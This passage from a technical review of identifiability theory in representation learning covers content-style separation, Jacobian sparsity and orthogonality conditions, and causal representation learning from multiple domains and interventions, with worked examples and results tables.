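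In simulations of this example with independent factors, R² was close to 1 for the shared factors and close to 0 for the others. The results on images were weaker. Yao and colleagues made pairs by changing a random subset of the factors, and measured how well the encoder separated individual factors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is full separation. Their method scored 0.42 on one dataset and 0.30 on another, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for an earlier method based on an autoencoder.

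### Choosing an augmentation means choosing the content

A factor that the augmentation never changes counts as content, however unimportant it is. If every photograph has a date stamp in the corner and no augmentation alters it, the theorem implies that the encoder will keep the date. The encoder discards a factor that always changes, and in theory it also discards one that changes in only 1% of pairs, because the loss is lowest when the encodings of the two views agree with probability one.

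Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore advise particular care in medical imaging. If doctors recognise a skin disease by its redness, for example, an encoder trained with colour distortion may discard that information.

The number of encoder outputs also matters. In further simulations, encoders with fewer outputs than content factors learned a mixture of the content, while encoders with more outputs encoded style in the extra ones, because this raises the entropy. The number of content factors is rarely known for real images.

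Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *InfoNCE* that researchers often crop images to just a few pixels, which probably changes every factor to some degree. If no factor stays exactly the same, there is no content to recover in the sense used in the proof above. Rusak and colleagues propose a modified contrastive loss that can recover the factors when all of them change by different amounts.

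In *Beyond DAGs*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also do not require the factors of a paired image and text to agree exactly. They assume that the image's factors are spread uniformly over a sphere and that the text's factors follow a particular bell-shaped distribution around them. Contrastive learning then recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. This is more precise than recovery as a block, but it requires knowing the shape of the distributions, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues assume only that the densities are smooth and positive.

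## Constraints on how factors shape the data

The guarantees that remain for unpaired data assume that content and style are independent within each domain. Real data often violate this assumption. Lighting depends on the object, because a photographer lights a face differently from a mountain. Wording depends on the kind of review, because people call a dish they like "tasty" but a film they like "thrilling". Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* that the dependence can also change between domains, for example when a cuisine is popular at home but not abroad.

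One way around the problem is to constrain the mixing function instead of the distribution of the factors. The constraints apply to its Jacobian, the table of rates at which each observed feature (such as a pixel value) changes with each factor. Some constraints require certain entries to be zero, while others require changes in content and changes in style to move the observation in perpendicular directions.

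### Sparse influence

Suppose three factors produce three features, and each feature depends on only two of the factors.

| Feature | Depends on z₁ | Depends on z₂ | Depends on z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | yes | yes | no |
| x₂ | no | yes | yes |
| x₃ | yes | no | yes |

This pattern has the property that *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) calls structural sparsity. For every factor, some set of features has only that factor in common. For instance, features x₁ and x₃ share only z₁. Equivalently, for any two factors, some feature depends on the first but not on the second.

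Mixing the factors makes some zero entries non-zero. If a model replaces z₁ and z₂ with two mixtures of them, x₂ and x₃ each depend on both mixtures, and the number of non-zero entries rises from six to eight. Zheng and colleagues therefore look for the model that fits the data with the fewest non-zero entries. This provably recovers the factors component-wise.

1. If a feature depends on a true factor, and that true factor depends on a learned factor, then the feature depends on the learned factor too. Several such effects could cancel at one point, but the theorem assumes that the Jacobian varies enough to prevent them from cancelling everywhere.
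2. The map between learned and true factors is invertible, so one can pair each true factor with a different learned factor on which it depends. By step 1, each learned factor influences at least the features that its partner influences. The learned model has no more non-zero entries than the true one, so it influences exactly those features.
3. Suppose z₁ also depended on the partner of z₂. That partner would then influence every feature that z₁ influences, and by step 2 so would z₂. Structural sparsity forbids this, so each true factor depends only on its own partner.

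Zheng and colleagues state the theorem for independent factors, although these steps don't use independence. They also assume equal numbers of features and factors. When there are more features than factors, as in images, their nonlinear result rules out only the solutions that come from rotating normally distributed factors. In a test on drawings of triangles, their method learned four factors that appear to match rotation, width, height and grey level, but they judged the match by eye.

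The condition is strict because an entry counts as zero only if it is zero for every setting of the factors. A pixel near the middle of a digit image belongs to the stroke in some images and to the background in others, so the stroke colour and the background colour both influence it. If this is true of every pixel, structural sparsity fails, even though the two colours affect almost separate sets of pixels in any single image. Zheng and colleagues give the example of microphones placed close together in a safari park, where every microphone records every animal.

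### Changing the sentiment of a text

Yan and colleagues assume only relative sparsity, distinguishing content from style by its influence on more features. They work with text, where content is the main topic and style is a detail such as sentiment or tense. The distribution of topics may differ between domains, so content here does not mean a block of latent factors with a shared distribution.

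One identifiability theorem assumes that every content factor influences more features than any style factor. Among the models that fit the data, training selects one whose learned style influences the fewest features, and this recovers content as a block. If the true content depended on a learned style factor, that factor would influence all the features of some content factor, which is more than a style factor unmixed with content would influence. This rules out solutions that rotate content by an angle that depends on style. The theorem doesn't require independence or multiple domains.

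The learned style could still depend on content. A second theorem rules this out by assuming that, in every pair of a content factor and a style factor, each factor influences some feature that the other doesn't. Training then also minimises the overlap between the features that learned content and learned style influence.

Yan and colleagues justify these assumptions by noting that tense, for instance, shows only in the verbs. But their definition, like that of Zheng and colleagues, includes every feature that a factor influences in at least one sentence. Verbs occur in different positions in different sentences, so tense may influence nearly every position. Yan and colleagues warn that the sparsity assumption may fail for images, where style can affect most pixels.

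MATTE is a variational autoencoder with penalties on the Jacobian. It first removes the effect of the topic from a sentence's style, then replaces the result with the average for sentences with the desired sentiment, and finally restores the effect of the topic. This should make the new wording fit the subject. An earlier method, CPVAE, failed to do this when it turned a complaint about an actor into praise for being flavourful.

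The researchers trained MATTE on about 1.3 million texts from four domains without sentiment labels, although they used 100 labelled sentences to find the average for positive sentiment. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of rewritten sentences that a classifier assigned to the desired sentiment. The G-score combines the classifier's confidence with the overlap between the new and original wording. The supervised method was trained with sentiment labels.

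| Texts | Accuracy, MATTE | Accuracy, supervised | G-score, MATTE | G-score, best other method without labels | G-score, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 32.4 | 36.2 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 32.1 |
| Restaurants | 34.3 | 82.0 | 26.3 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
| Products | 34.5 | 60.5 | 35.7 | 30.1 | 47.7 |
| News | 38.5 | 84.3 | 29.0 | 20.3 | 38.7 |

MATTE had the best G-score among the methods without labels on all four datasets, but it failed to change the sentiment in about two thirds of cases. Three human judges, who could give ties, ranked it best overall for 58.5% of sentences, compared with 41.0% for Optimus, a larger pretrained model. They rated Optimus higher for fluency and for keeping the original meaning.

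Yan and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. These are the results for restaurant reviews, where overlap is the similarity to the original wording.

| Version | Accuracy | Overlap | G-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (CPVAE) | 14.5 | 51.5 | 16.8 |
| Domains added, style independent of content | 61.9 | 25.7 | 21.2 |
| Style depends on content | 22.1 | 49.0 | 26.0 |
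| Penalty for broad style influence added | 13.2 | 56.3 | 14.6 |
| Penalty for overlapping influence added | 33.7 | 49.1 | 25.8 |
| Full method | 34.3 | 50.1 | 26.3 |

Adding the domains and letting style depend on content each raised the G-score by between four and five points here, while the later additions, including both sparsity penalties, together raised it by less than half a point. The later additions helped more on film reviews (from 21.9 to 25.9) and news (from 21.4 to 29.0). Yan and colleagues take the rise in overlap after the first penalty as confirmation of their content theorem. But a penalty that only weakened style would also raise overlap, because the model would copy more of the original sentence. The fall in accuracy is consistent with that explanation.

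### Partial sparsity with fewer domains

Sparsity can also reduce the number of domains needed by methods based on changing distributions. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. The standard proof needs 2n + 1 domains because each of the n factors adds two unknowns to its equations. If the sparse pattern already rules out a true factor's dependence on a particular learned factor, the corresponding unknowns are zero, and fewer equations are enough to solve for the rest.

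The number of domains needed depends on the size of the groups of factors that the pattern leaves unseparated. Li and colleagues consider the factors that influence one set of features but not another, and they need 2m + 1 domains to separate m such factors. With ten factors and groups of at most three, seven domains can be enough instead of 21, provided that their distributions differ in the required way. With fewer domains, it may still be possible to recover a group as a block. If every factor influences every feature, the requirement returns to 2n + 1 domains for n factors.

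This means that neither assumption has to hold completely. However, the factors must still be independent of one another within each domain, so it doesn't help when content and style are dependent.

### When every factor influences every feature

Timilsina and colleagues object that sparsity may fail in single-cell data, which record the activity of many genes in individual cells, because each hidden factor may influence most genes. They cite *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, but its experiment used simulated cells and doesn't show how densely factors act in real ones. Zheng and colleagues, in contrast, cite evidence that active interactions in gene regulation are often sparse. The objection is therefore a reason to check for sparsity before relying on it, but it doesn't establish that biological data violate it.

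*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* replaces the zeros with a condition on how varied the influences are. With two factors, each feature can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its rates of change with respect to those factors. The points must lie within a diamond and spread out enough to enclose the largest ellipse that fits inside the diamond. Roughly, each factor needs at least one feature that it strongly increases and one that it strongly decreases, so there must be at least twice as many features as factors. Training maximises the volume spanned by the Jacobian's columns while limiting the total influence on each feature.

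The theorem gives component-wise recovery even if the factors depend on each other and no entry of the Jacobian is zero. In simulations with three factors, R² was 0.90 with 40 features but fell to 0.64 with five, below the minimum of six. In simulated cells where five transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) controlled 178 genes, the method's MCC was close to 1, compared with 0.66 for a method that penalises dense influence.

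### Perpendicular changes of content and style

Timilsina and colleagues propose a condition designed specifically for content and style. Let J_c be the columns of the Jacobian of g that belong to content, and J_s the columns that belong to style. Content-style differential independence means that

J_c(c, s)ᵀ · J_s(c, s) = 0 for every c and s.

Under this condition, any small change in content moves the image in a direction perpendicular to the direction of any small change in style. Slant and stroke thickness may still have overlapping effects on the image, because both belong to content. The condition doesn't restrict how often particular combinations of content and style occur, so style may depend on content.

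Even the simple example of digits satisfies the orthogonality condition only approximately. Suppose a grey digit has 40 pixels on the edge of the stroke, each half covered, and 640 background pixels. Thickening the stroke changes the edge pixels, while changing the background brightness affects the background pixels and the uncovered halves of the edge pixels. The two changes overlap only at the edge, and the angle between them is about 83 degrees. The angle between a sideways shift of the digit and a change in background brightness is closer to 90 degrees, because the overlap at the advancing edges cancels the overlap at the retreating edges.

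The angle also depends on how the data are measured. If content moves a two-pixel image in the direction (1, 1) and style moves it in the direction (1, −1), the two directions are perpendicular. Doubling the scale of the first pixel changes them to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular. A change of contrast or colour format can therefore violate the condition. Zeros in the Jacobian remain zero when individual pixels are rescaled in this way.

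According to Timilsina and colleagues' theorem, both blocks are identifiable if the true model satisfies this condition and domain variability, and the learned model also has perpendicular blocks and matches the data in every domain. The proof uses orthogonality only to recover style. It takes as given that the learned content ĉ is an invertible function of the true content, and continues as follows, with hats marking the learned model.

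1. Change only the true style. The learned content stays fixed, so the image moves entirely in directions that belong to the learned style. There are equally many style factors in both models, so the true and learned style directions span the same space.
2. Change only the true content. By the chain rule, J_c = Ĵ_s·(∂ŝ/∂c) + Ĵ_c·(∂ĉ/∂c).
3. Project both sides onto the space of style directions. The left side vanishes because the true model is orthogonal, and the last term vanishes because the learned model is. This leaves Ĵ_s·(∂ŝ/∂c) = 0.
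4. The columns of Ĵ_s are linearly independent, so ∂ŝ/∂c = 0. The learned style therefore depends only on the true style.

Statistical independence between content and style could not justify this conclusion, because rotating style by an angle that depends on content preserves independence, whereas orthogonality rules out such a rotation.

### Rotations of content

The theorem relies on domain variability to recover content, and continuous factors cannot satisfy this condition. Timilsina and colleagues do not use orthogonality to recover content, but orthogonality rules out the main counterexample, in which the learned content is the true content rotated by an angle that depends on style.

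Take two content factors and one style factor. The learned model is ĝ(ĉ, ŝ) = g(R(−θ(ŝ))·ĉ, ŝ), where R is a rotation and θ is the style-dependent angle. Differentiating gives

∂ĝ/∂ĉ = J_c·R(−θ) and ∂ĝ/∂ŝ = J_s − θ′·J_c·c⊥,

where c⊥ = (−c₂, c₁) is the true content turned by 90 degrees. The extra term appears because changing the learned style while holding the learned content fixed also turns the true content. Since J_cᵀ·J_s = 0, the product of the two learned blocks is

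(∂ĝ/∂ĉ)ᵀ·(∂ĝ/∂ŝ) = −θ′·R(θ)·J_cᵀ·J_c·c⊥.

The content columns are linearly independent, so the matrix J_cᵀ·J_c is invertible. The product is then zero only where θ′ or the content is zero. The learned model can therefore be orthogonal everywhere only if the angle is constant, and a constant rotation mixes the content factors only with one another.

### What could replace domain variability

Excluding this rotation does not exclude every other error. Suppose an image consists of two pixels, whose values are simply c and s. The factors are jointly normal with mean zero and a correlation of 0.5 in both domains. Content has standard deviation 1 in both, while style has standard deviation 1 in the first and 2 in the second. A learned model can use

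ĉ = 3c − s and ŝ = c + 3s.

These directions are perpendicular, so the learned model satisfies the orthogonality condition. The variance of ĉ is 9 − 3 + 1 = 7 in the first domain and 9 − 6 + 4 = 7 in the second, so the learned content has the same distribution in both. The model fits the data perfectly, but ĉ mixes style with content. Orthogonality and matching the data are therefore not enough to identify content when content and style depend on each other, even with one factor of each kind. A third domain in which style had standard deviation 3 would reveal the error, because the variance of ĉ there would be 9 rather than 7.

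Any condition that recovers one of the two blocks is a sufficient replacement. The proof above shows that recovering content also recovers style, and it works equally well with the roles exchanged. If the learned style is an invertible function of the true style, changing only the learned content moves the image in true content directions. By orthogonality, the true content then cannot depend on the learned style.

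For unpaired data, the density-ratio condition described earlier recovers style as a block from n_s + 1 suitable domains. Adding orthogonality also recovers content, which the density-ratio condition alone could not guarantee with two or more content factors. However, the density-ratio argument assumes that content and style are independent, an assumption that differential independence was meant to avoid.

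Paired examples are an alternative when style depends on content. The invertible-encoder version of von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem shows that content can be recovered from such pairs without assuming that content and style are independent. Orthogonality can then be used to recover style.

One could also require domain variability only for the sets the proof uses, which are those that a smooth encoder with perpendicular blocks sends to a small region of learned content. This assumption would be weaker than the original, and the arbitrary patchworks that always violate the original might not matter. But it would be hard to check in practice, and it comes close to assuming that no wrong model fits the data. The two-pixel example violates even this version, so it would still constrain the domains.

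### Imperfect orthogonality

Timilsina and colleagues also bound the leakage into style when the true mixing function is only approximately orthogonal. If every content direction makes an angle of at least 90° − ξ with every style direction, then

‖∂ŝ/∂c‖ ≤ sin ξ · ‖J_c‖ / σ_min(Ĵ_s).

The left side is the largest rate at which the learned style changes with the true content. ‖J_c‖ is the most the image can change per unit of content, and σ_min(Ĵ_s) is the least it can change per unit of learned style. In the example of stroke thickness and background brightness, ξ is about 7 degrees, so sin ξ is about 0.12. If one unit of each changed the image equally, a unit of thickness would change the learned brightness by at most 0.12 units. The bound is much weaker if some learned style factor hardly affects the image.

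The bound again assumes that the learned content is correct, and also that the learned model is exactly orthogonal and still fits the data. If the true mixing function is not orthogonal and there are two or more content factors, such a model may not exist, and training then has to trade orthogonality against fit.

### Training with random probes

In practice, training adds the following penalty, averaged over generated images:

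‖Ĵ_sᵀ·Ĵ_c‖² / (‖Ĵ_s‖²·‖Ĵ_c‖² + ε).

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the sizes of the two blocks stops the network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking their effects. Because the penalty averages over directions, it can be small even when a weak style factor is far from perpendicular to content.

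Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass through the network for each pixel value, or 49,152 passes for a 128 by 128 colour image. Timilsina and colleagues instead draw a random vector v, called a probe, with one independent standard normal number per pixel value. One backward pass gives both Ĵ_cᵀ·v and Ĵ_sᵀ·v. Averaging (Ĵ_sᵀ·v)·(Ĵ_cᵀ·v)ᵀ over many probes gives an unbiased estimate of Ĵ_sᵀ·Ĵ_c, because the expected value of v·vᵀ is the identity matrix.

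The experiments used eight probes per image for digits and four for faces. So few probes make the estimate noisy, and squaring an average over K probes adds roughly 1/K to the penalty. This addition is about the same for every network, so it should hardly affect which network training selects. On animal faces, training took 30.1 hours, compared with 28.3 for Shrestha and Fu's block-independence method.

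To make content and style dependent, the generator feeds some of the same random numbers into both. The networks that produce content and style are supposed to be invertible, so one could recover the shared numbers from the content alone. Content therefore completely determines part of the style. This does not quite match the theory, because the paper's argument for an invertible generator assumes that all combinations of content and style can occur.

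### Experiments on digits and faces

The digits experiment had one domain with coloured digits and one with coloured backgrounds. The colour depended only mildly on the digit. For each digit, three of the ten colours appeared about 2% of the time each, and the other seven about 13% each. The table gives the R² of a linear regression from the learned factors to the true ones.

| Method | R² for content | R² for style |
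|---|---|---|
| Block independence | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Dependent blocks, no orthogonality penalty | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Dependent blocks with orthogonality penalty | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The penalty improved the recovery of style much more than content, as expected from the proof. Allowing dependence without the penalty gave the worst results, presumably because it removed one constraint without adding another.

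Timilsina and colleagues then translated faces between domains. The table includes StarGANv2, a dedicated translation system that doesn't learn a content-style model. Lower FID and higher diversity are better.

| Method | FID, animals | Diversity, animals | FID, human faces | Diversity, human faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGANv2 | 15.0 | 0.36 | 14.3 | 0.31 |
| Xie and colleagues | 17.6 | 0.37 | 19.7 | 0.20 |
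| Block independence | 10.5 | 0.41 | 24.6 | 0.28 |
| Differential independence | 7.1 | 0.44 | 12.9 | 0.31 |

The new method had the best FID on both datasets. On animals, it beat Shrestha and Fu's block-independence method by 3.4 points. That method's own score differed by about as much between this table (10.5) and its original paper (13.74), so differences in implementation can matter as much as the choice of method. On human faces, the block-independence method did worse here (24.6) than in its original paper (16.61), but the new method's 12.9 is better than both.

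FID doesn't measure whether a translation keeps the right pose or breed, so the sample images are more informative here. With the penalty, changing the learned content altered an animal's pose but kept the animal the same. Without it, the same change turned a tiger into a leopard. The rest of the network was identical in both versions, so the penalty probably made the difference. The network's design also helps, because it receives content in its first five layers and style in the later ones, and early layers in such generators mostly control coarse features like pose.

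### Orthogonality for every factor

Differential independence extends independent mechanism analysis from single factors to blocks. In independent mechanism analysis, Gresele and colleagues require the Jacobian columns of all factors to be perpendicular to one another, so that each factor changes the data in its own direction. This requirement comes from the principle in causality research that the separate mechanisms in a process carry no information about each other and do not influence each other.

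Gresele and colleagues measure departures from orthogonality by adding the logarithms of the lengths of the Jacobian's columns and subtracting the logarithm of the absolute value of its determinant. If x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂, the columns are (1, 1) and (0, 1), with lengths 1.41 and 1, and the determinant is 1, so the measure is 0.35. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) explains that the measure is never negative and is zero only if the columns are perpendicular. When the measure is zero for the true mixing function, it can distinguish that function from common wrong solutions, including Darmois's ranking construction.

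Requiring the columns to have length 1 as well would be too strict. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that, when there are as many factors as features, the mixing function would then have to be a rotation or reflection followed by a shift, so it could not be nonlinear. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* compares some less restrictive classes for independent factors.

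| Mixing function | Condition on the Jacobian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | perpendicular columns of equal length | factors recovered up to order, sign, shift and a common scale |
| Orthogonal | perpendicular columns of any length | local result only |
| Volume-preserving | determinant equal to 1 | factors not recovered |

The conformal result for three or more factors assumes that at most one of them is normally distributed. Few functions are conformal when there are three or more factors and the same number of features, but many more are when an image has more pixels than factors.

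The local result for orthogonal functions means that one cannot gradually deform the true mixing function into a wrong one while keeping the function orthogonal, preserving the data distribution and leaving the function unchanged near the edges of the factors' range. General smooth functions, which need not be orthogonal, allow deformations that meet the other two conditions. The result does not rule out wrong solutions that gradual deformation cannot reach.

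When the true factors are horizontal and vertical position and the data form a round normal cloud in the plane, polar coordinates are a wrong solution that the data cannot rule out. Distance from the centre and angle are also independent factors with perpendicular effects. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* treats such cases as exceptional because they require a perfectly round distribution. A second domain can also resolve the ambiguity. If its cloud is stretched horizontally, for example, horizontal and vertical position are still independent, but distance and angle are not.

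## Factors that cause one another

Suppose three factors describe photographs of city streets: how hard it is raining, how wet the road is and how much glare the road reflects. Rain wets the road, and a wet road reflects more light. A causal graph represents this with an arrow from each factor to the factors it directly affects:

rain → wetness → glare.

Within any one city, roads are wetter in photographs taken in heavy rain, so the factors are dependent. The proof that 2n + 1 domains are enough therefore does not apply, because it requires the log density to be a sum of terms with one factor each. Here the log density is log p(rain) + log p(wetness | rain) + log p(glare | wetness), and the last two terms each involve two factors.

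Each term describes one causal mechanism, and the mechanisms can differ between cities. Better drains leave less water on the road for the same rain, and a rougher surface gives less glare for the same wetness. *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines what such changes reveal about the factors when nobody knows which mechanisms changed or how.

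### Recovering the links between factors

Zhang and colleagues consider all models that reproduce the data in every domain and choose the one with the fewest links between factors. Two factors are linked if they remain dependent when all the others are held fixed. Rain and wetness are linked, and so are wetness and glare. Rain and glare are not, because among photographs of equally wet roads, knowing about the rain does not help predict the glare.

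These links normally form the moralized graph, which is made from the causal graph by joining any two factors that have a common effect and then removing the arrowheads. The street example has no common effects, so its moralized graph is rain – wetness – glare. In the graph wetness → glare ← headlights, wetness and headlight brightness may be independent overall, but among photographs with the same glare, dimmer headlights suggest a wetter road. The moralized graph therefore also joins wetness and headlights, forming a triangle.

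The proof that the data determine the links again counts unknowns in a system of linear equations.

1. Choose two learned factors without a link. The mixed second derivative of the learned log density with respect to them is zero.
2. In terms of the true factors, this gives an equation with two unknowns for each factor, as before, plus one for each link. With n factors and M links there are 2n + M unknowns, so 2n + M + 1 sufficiently different domains force them all to be zero.
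3. It follows that no true factor depends on both of the chosen learned factors. It also follows that if two true factors have a link, one cannot depend on the first learned factor while the other depends on the second.
4. Pair each true factor with a different learned factor on which it depends. By step 3, whenever two true factors have a link, their partners must have one too. The learned model has the fewest links possible, so it has exactly the true ones.

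A chain of four factors has three links and needs 2·4 + 3 + 1 = 12 domains, compared with nine for four independent factors. M is the number of links in the moralized graph, which can be greater than the number of arrows in the causal graph. If two factors cause a third and the third causes a fourth, there are three arrows but four links, so 13 domains are needed.

A model with independent factors has no causal links between its factors, so it cannot fit data from all these domains if any true factor causes another. In a single domain, however, Darmois's ranking construction always produces independent factors.

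The domains must differ in how strongly the factors influence one another. Suppose wetness equals a times rain plus independent noise, and the cities differ only in their rainfall and noise. Rain and "wetness minus a times rain" are then independent in every city, so a model can fit perfectly with these as its factors instead of rain and wetness. For normal noise with variance σ², the log density has a mixed second derivative of a/σ² and a second derivative of −1/σ² with respect to wetness. If a is constant, the first is −a times the second in every city, so the equations in step 2 cannot all be independent.

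### Which factors stay mixed

Zhang and colleagues call factor A an intimate neighbour of factor B if A is linked to B and to all of B's other neighbours. They prove that each learned factor is a function of one true factor and, at most, that true factor's intimate neighbours.

| True factor | Neighbours | May be mixed with |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | wetness | wetness |
| Wetness | rain, glare | nothing |
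| Glare | wetness | wetness |

Wetness is recovered up to an invertible rescaling, but the learned "rain" could be rain plus wetness. No number of cities can rule this out. When wetness is held fixed, adding it to rain only shifts the values by a constant, so the new factor still has no link to glare. The new model has the same two links and fits every city as well as the original.

In the triangle, every factor is an intimate neighbour of the other two. The theorem requires ten domains in this case but does not separate any of the factors, because any smooth invertible mixture of three factors has at most three links. More links do not always mean more ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues give an example with six factors in which only one can stay mixed with others.

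The links also do not determine the direction of causation. The chain rain → wetness → glare has the same moralized graph as the reversed chain and as a graph in which wetness causes both rain and glare.

In simulations with four factors, most learned factors closely matched a single true factor, even for two causes of a common effect, which the theorem allows to mix. The training method may explain this, because it penalised arrows instead of links, and mixing two independent causes would usually require an extra arrow between the learned factors.

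### Classifying images from a new domain

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a label to the same kind of graph and uses it to classify images from a new domain, given labelled images from several others. In its example, the horse's head is a cause of the label "horse", and a saddle is an effect of the label. A background element, perhaps a riding school, can be a co-cause, meaning another cause of the saddle.

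The label's causes, effects and co-causes together contain everything in the image that helps to predict the label. With 2n + M + 1 suitable domains, and enough variation between the classes, the data determine these factors as one block. But knowing the block is often not enough to predict the label in a new domain, because the correct adjustment depends on which factors are causes and which are effects.

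Suppose saddles appear in 50% of horse images and 5% of other images, and horses make up 20% of the images in the labelled domains. The probability that an image with a saddle shows a horse is then 71%. In the new domain, saddles appear in 27.5% of images, up from 14%. If the saddle is an effect of the label and its mechanism is unchanged, horses must now make up half of the images, and the probability rises to 91%. If the saddle were a cause of the label and the label's mechanism were unchanged, the probability would still be 71%.

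Ng and colleagues therefore split the prediction into two parts:

P(label | image) ∝ P(effects | label, co-causes) · P(label | causes).

If the first part changes between domains in only a few ways, and a further independence condition holds, then unlabelled images from the new domain determine both parts.

To separate the three groups, they assume that each factor's intimate neighbours, apart from the label, belong to the same group as that factor. This assumption excludes the simplest case, although they call it mild. An effect, its co-cause and the label always form a triangle. The assumption therefore fails unless the effect and the co-cause each have a further neighbour that the other lacks, because otherwise at least one is an intimate neighbour of the other.

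Their method averaged 77.3% accuracy on Office-Home and 93.7% on PACS, compared with 76.2% and 93.5% for the earlier method of Kong and colleagues. On Office-Home, accuracy fell to 75.9% without the autoencoder losses, so these account for the gain. These accuracies don't show whether the method found the causes and effects. Identifying even one cause, one effect and one co-cause requires eight domains, and each collection has four.

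### Recovering the arrows

Stronger assumptions about the mechanisms can make it possible to identify the direction of causation. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each factor is a function of its causes plus normal noise. Glare, which causes nothing else, then enters the log density only through the term −(glare − f(wetness))²/(2σ²). The second derivative of the log density with respect to glare is therefore constant, so differentiating it again with respect to any factor gives zero. For a factor that has effects, nonlinear mechanisms generally make some of these third derivatives non-zero. The method uses this difference to find a factor without effects, takes its neighbours as its causes, removes it and repeats the process.

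Another approach uses interventions, which are changes to particular mechanisms. A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, as if trucks sprayed random amounts of water on the road regardless of the rain. A soft intervention, such as installing better drains, changes how wetness responds to rain without removing the rain's influence.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, assume two different perfect interventions on each factor, such as light and heavy spraying. Each intervention provides one domain. The researcher must know which domains form a pair, but not which factor the pair alters.

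The proof uses density ratios, as does Li and colleagues' proof for the style block. For the spraying pair, only the mechanism for wetness differs between the two domains, so the ratio of their densities depends only on wetness. In the learned model, this ratio depends on only one learned factor. If the ratio steadily rises or falls with wetness, changing any other learned factor therefore leaves wetness unchanged.

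For rain → wetness → glare, the three theorems compare as follows.

| Theorem | Domains | Changes between domains | Factors recovered separately | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 | any mechanisms, varied enough | wetness | no |
| Ng and colleagues | 14 | any mechanisms, with normal noise | rain and wetness | yes |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | 6 | paired perfect interventions on single factors | all three | yes |

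The last theorem needs the fewest domains and recovers the most, but its data are the hardest to obtain, because each intervention must alter a single hidden factor and disconnect it from its causes. Ng and colleagues point out that genetic experiments often use soft interventions, such as RNA interference, which do not disconnect the factor. They also prove that, for interventions on single factors, knowing which domains share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling. With one pair per factor, the targets of the "unknown" interventions are therefore known except for the factors' labels.

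Perfect interventions rule out false solutions such as "wetness minus *a* times rain". This quantity is independent of rain under the usual mechanism, but depends on rain when the trucks set the wetness.

For two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only one perfect intervention on each and a dataset known to be unaltered. They also assume that altered and unaltered mechanisms do not coincide exactly in ways that could let a model confuse the two interventions. In tests on 50 simulated two-factor systems, models with the correct graph and intervention targets had an MCC close to 1, while models with the wrong ones did not recover the factors. The correct model also fitted held-out data best in most cases, so fit can usually guide the choice of graph.

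Even with perfect interventions, the scale of each factor remains arbitrary, so the model cannot predict how many millimetres of water a storm will leave. However, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a standard measure of causal strength does not depend on the scale. It is based on how much removing an arrow from the causal graph changes the joint distribution. Researchers could use it to compare how strongly rain affects wetness in different cities.

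Recovering only the graph can take less data. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) shows that, under certain conditions on the graph, this requires at most one unknown intervention per hidden factor.

### Recovering the changing factors as a block

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (causal representation learning), by Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), aims only to recover the factors whose mechanisms change, as a single block. The interventions can be soft, and each can alter an unknown set of several factors. The two main conditions are that every cause of a factor in the block is also in the block, and that the gradients of the log density ratios include as many independent directions as the block has factors. A block of m factors therefore needs at least m altered domains and one unaltered domain. The number of factors in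 the block must also be known.

Suppose cities differ in their rainfall and drains but have the same road surfaces. Rain and wetness form the block. The distribution of glare also changes, but only because wetness does, so the mechanism for glare cancels in the density ratios. Three cities can then be enough to recover rain and wetness together. If only the drains differed, wetness alone would form the block, and the theorem would not apply because rain, a cause of wetness, would be outside the block.

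This theorem extends the density-ratio result of Li and colleagues, whose argument relied on content and style being independent. It allows the factors that change between domains to influence the others, provided the others respond in the same way in every domain. It doesn't cover cases where content has a fixed mechanism and influences a changing style, as when photographers choose the lighting to suit their subject. It also doesn't guarantee that the remaining learned numbers are free of the changing factors.

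Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. The first test used paired perfect interventions on single joints, so it met the stricter conditions for component-wise recovery. They trained without labels but used a separate set of 1,000 samples to calibrate the scale of each learned number. The root-mean-square error ranged from 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 degrees for the worst. A supervised method with labels for 5% of the data was more accurate on four of the six joints, mostly by small margins. With all the labels, the supervised method's errors were between 2 and 6 degrees.

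The second test used videos in which one joint moved most but the others moved too, which violated the conditions of the block theorem. The encoder had 32 outputs, and a penalty was used to concentrate the changes between domains in a chosen group of them. This group predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 without the penalty. The R² for all 32 outputs fell from 0.77 to 0.67, so the penalty lost some information about the angles but gathered most of the rest into the chosen group. Only the joint angles varied in these images, so the test is weaker evidence that the method can keep other kinds of factor, such as lighting, out of the group.

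## Which conditions are necessary

Most of the theorems so far give sufficient conditions, meaning that if the conditions hold, the data determine the factors. When one of these conditions fails, the theorem no longer applies, but the factors may still be identifiable. A condition is necessary only if no method could recover the factors without it. Shrestha and Fu acknowledge that researchers do not yet fully understand the necessary conditions for separating content from style.

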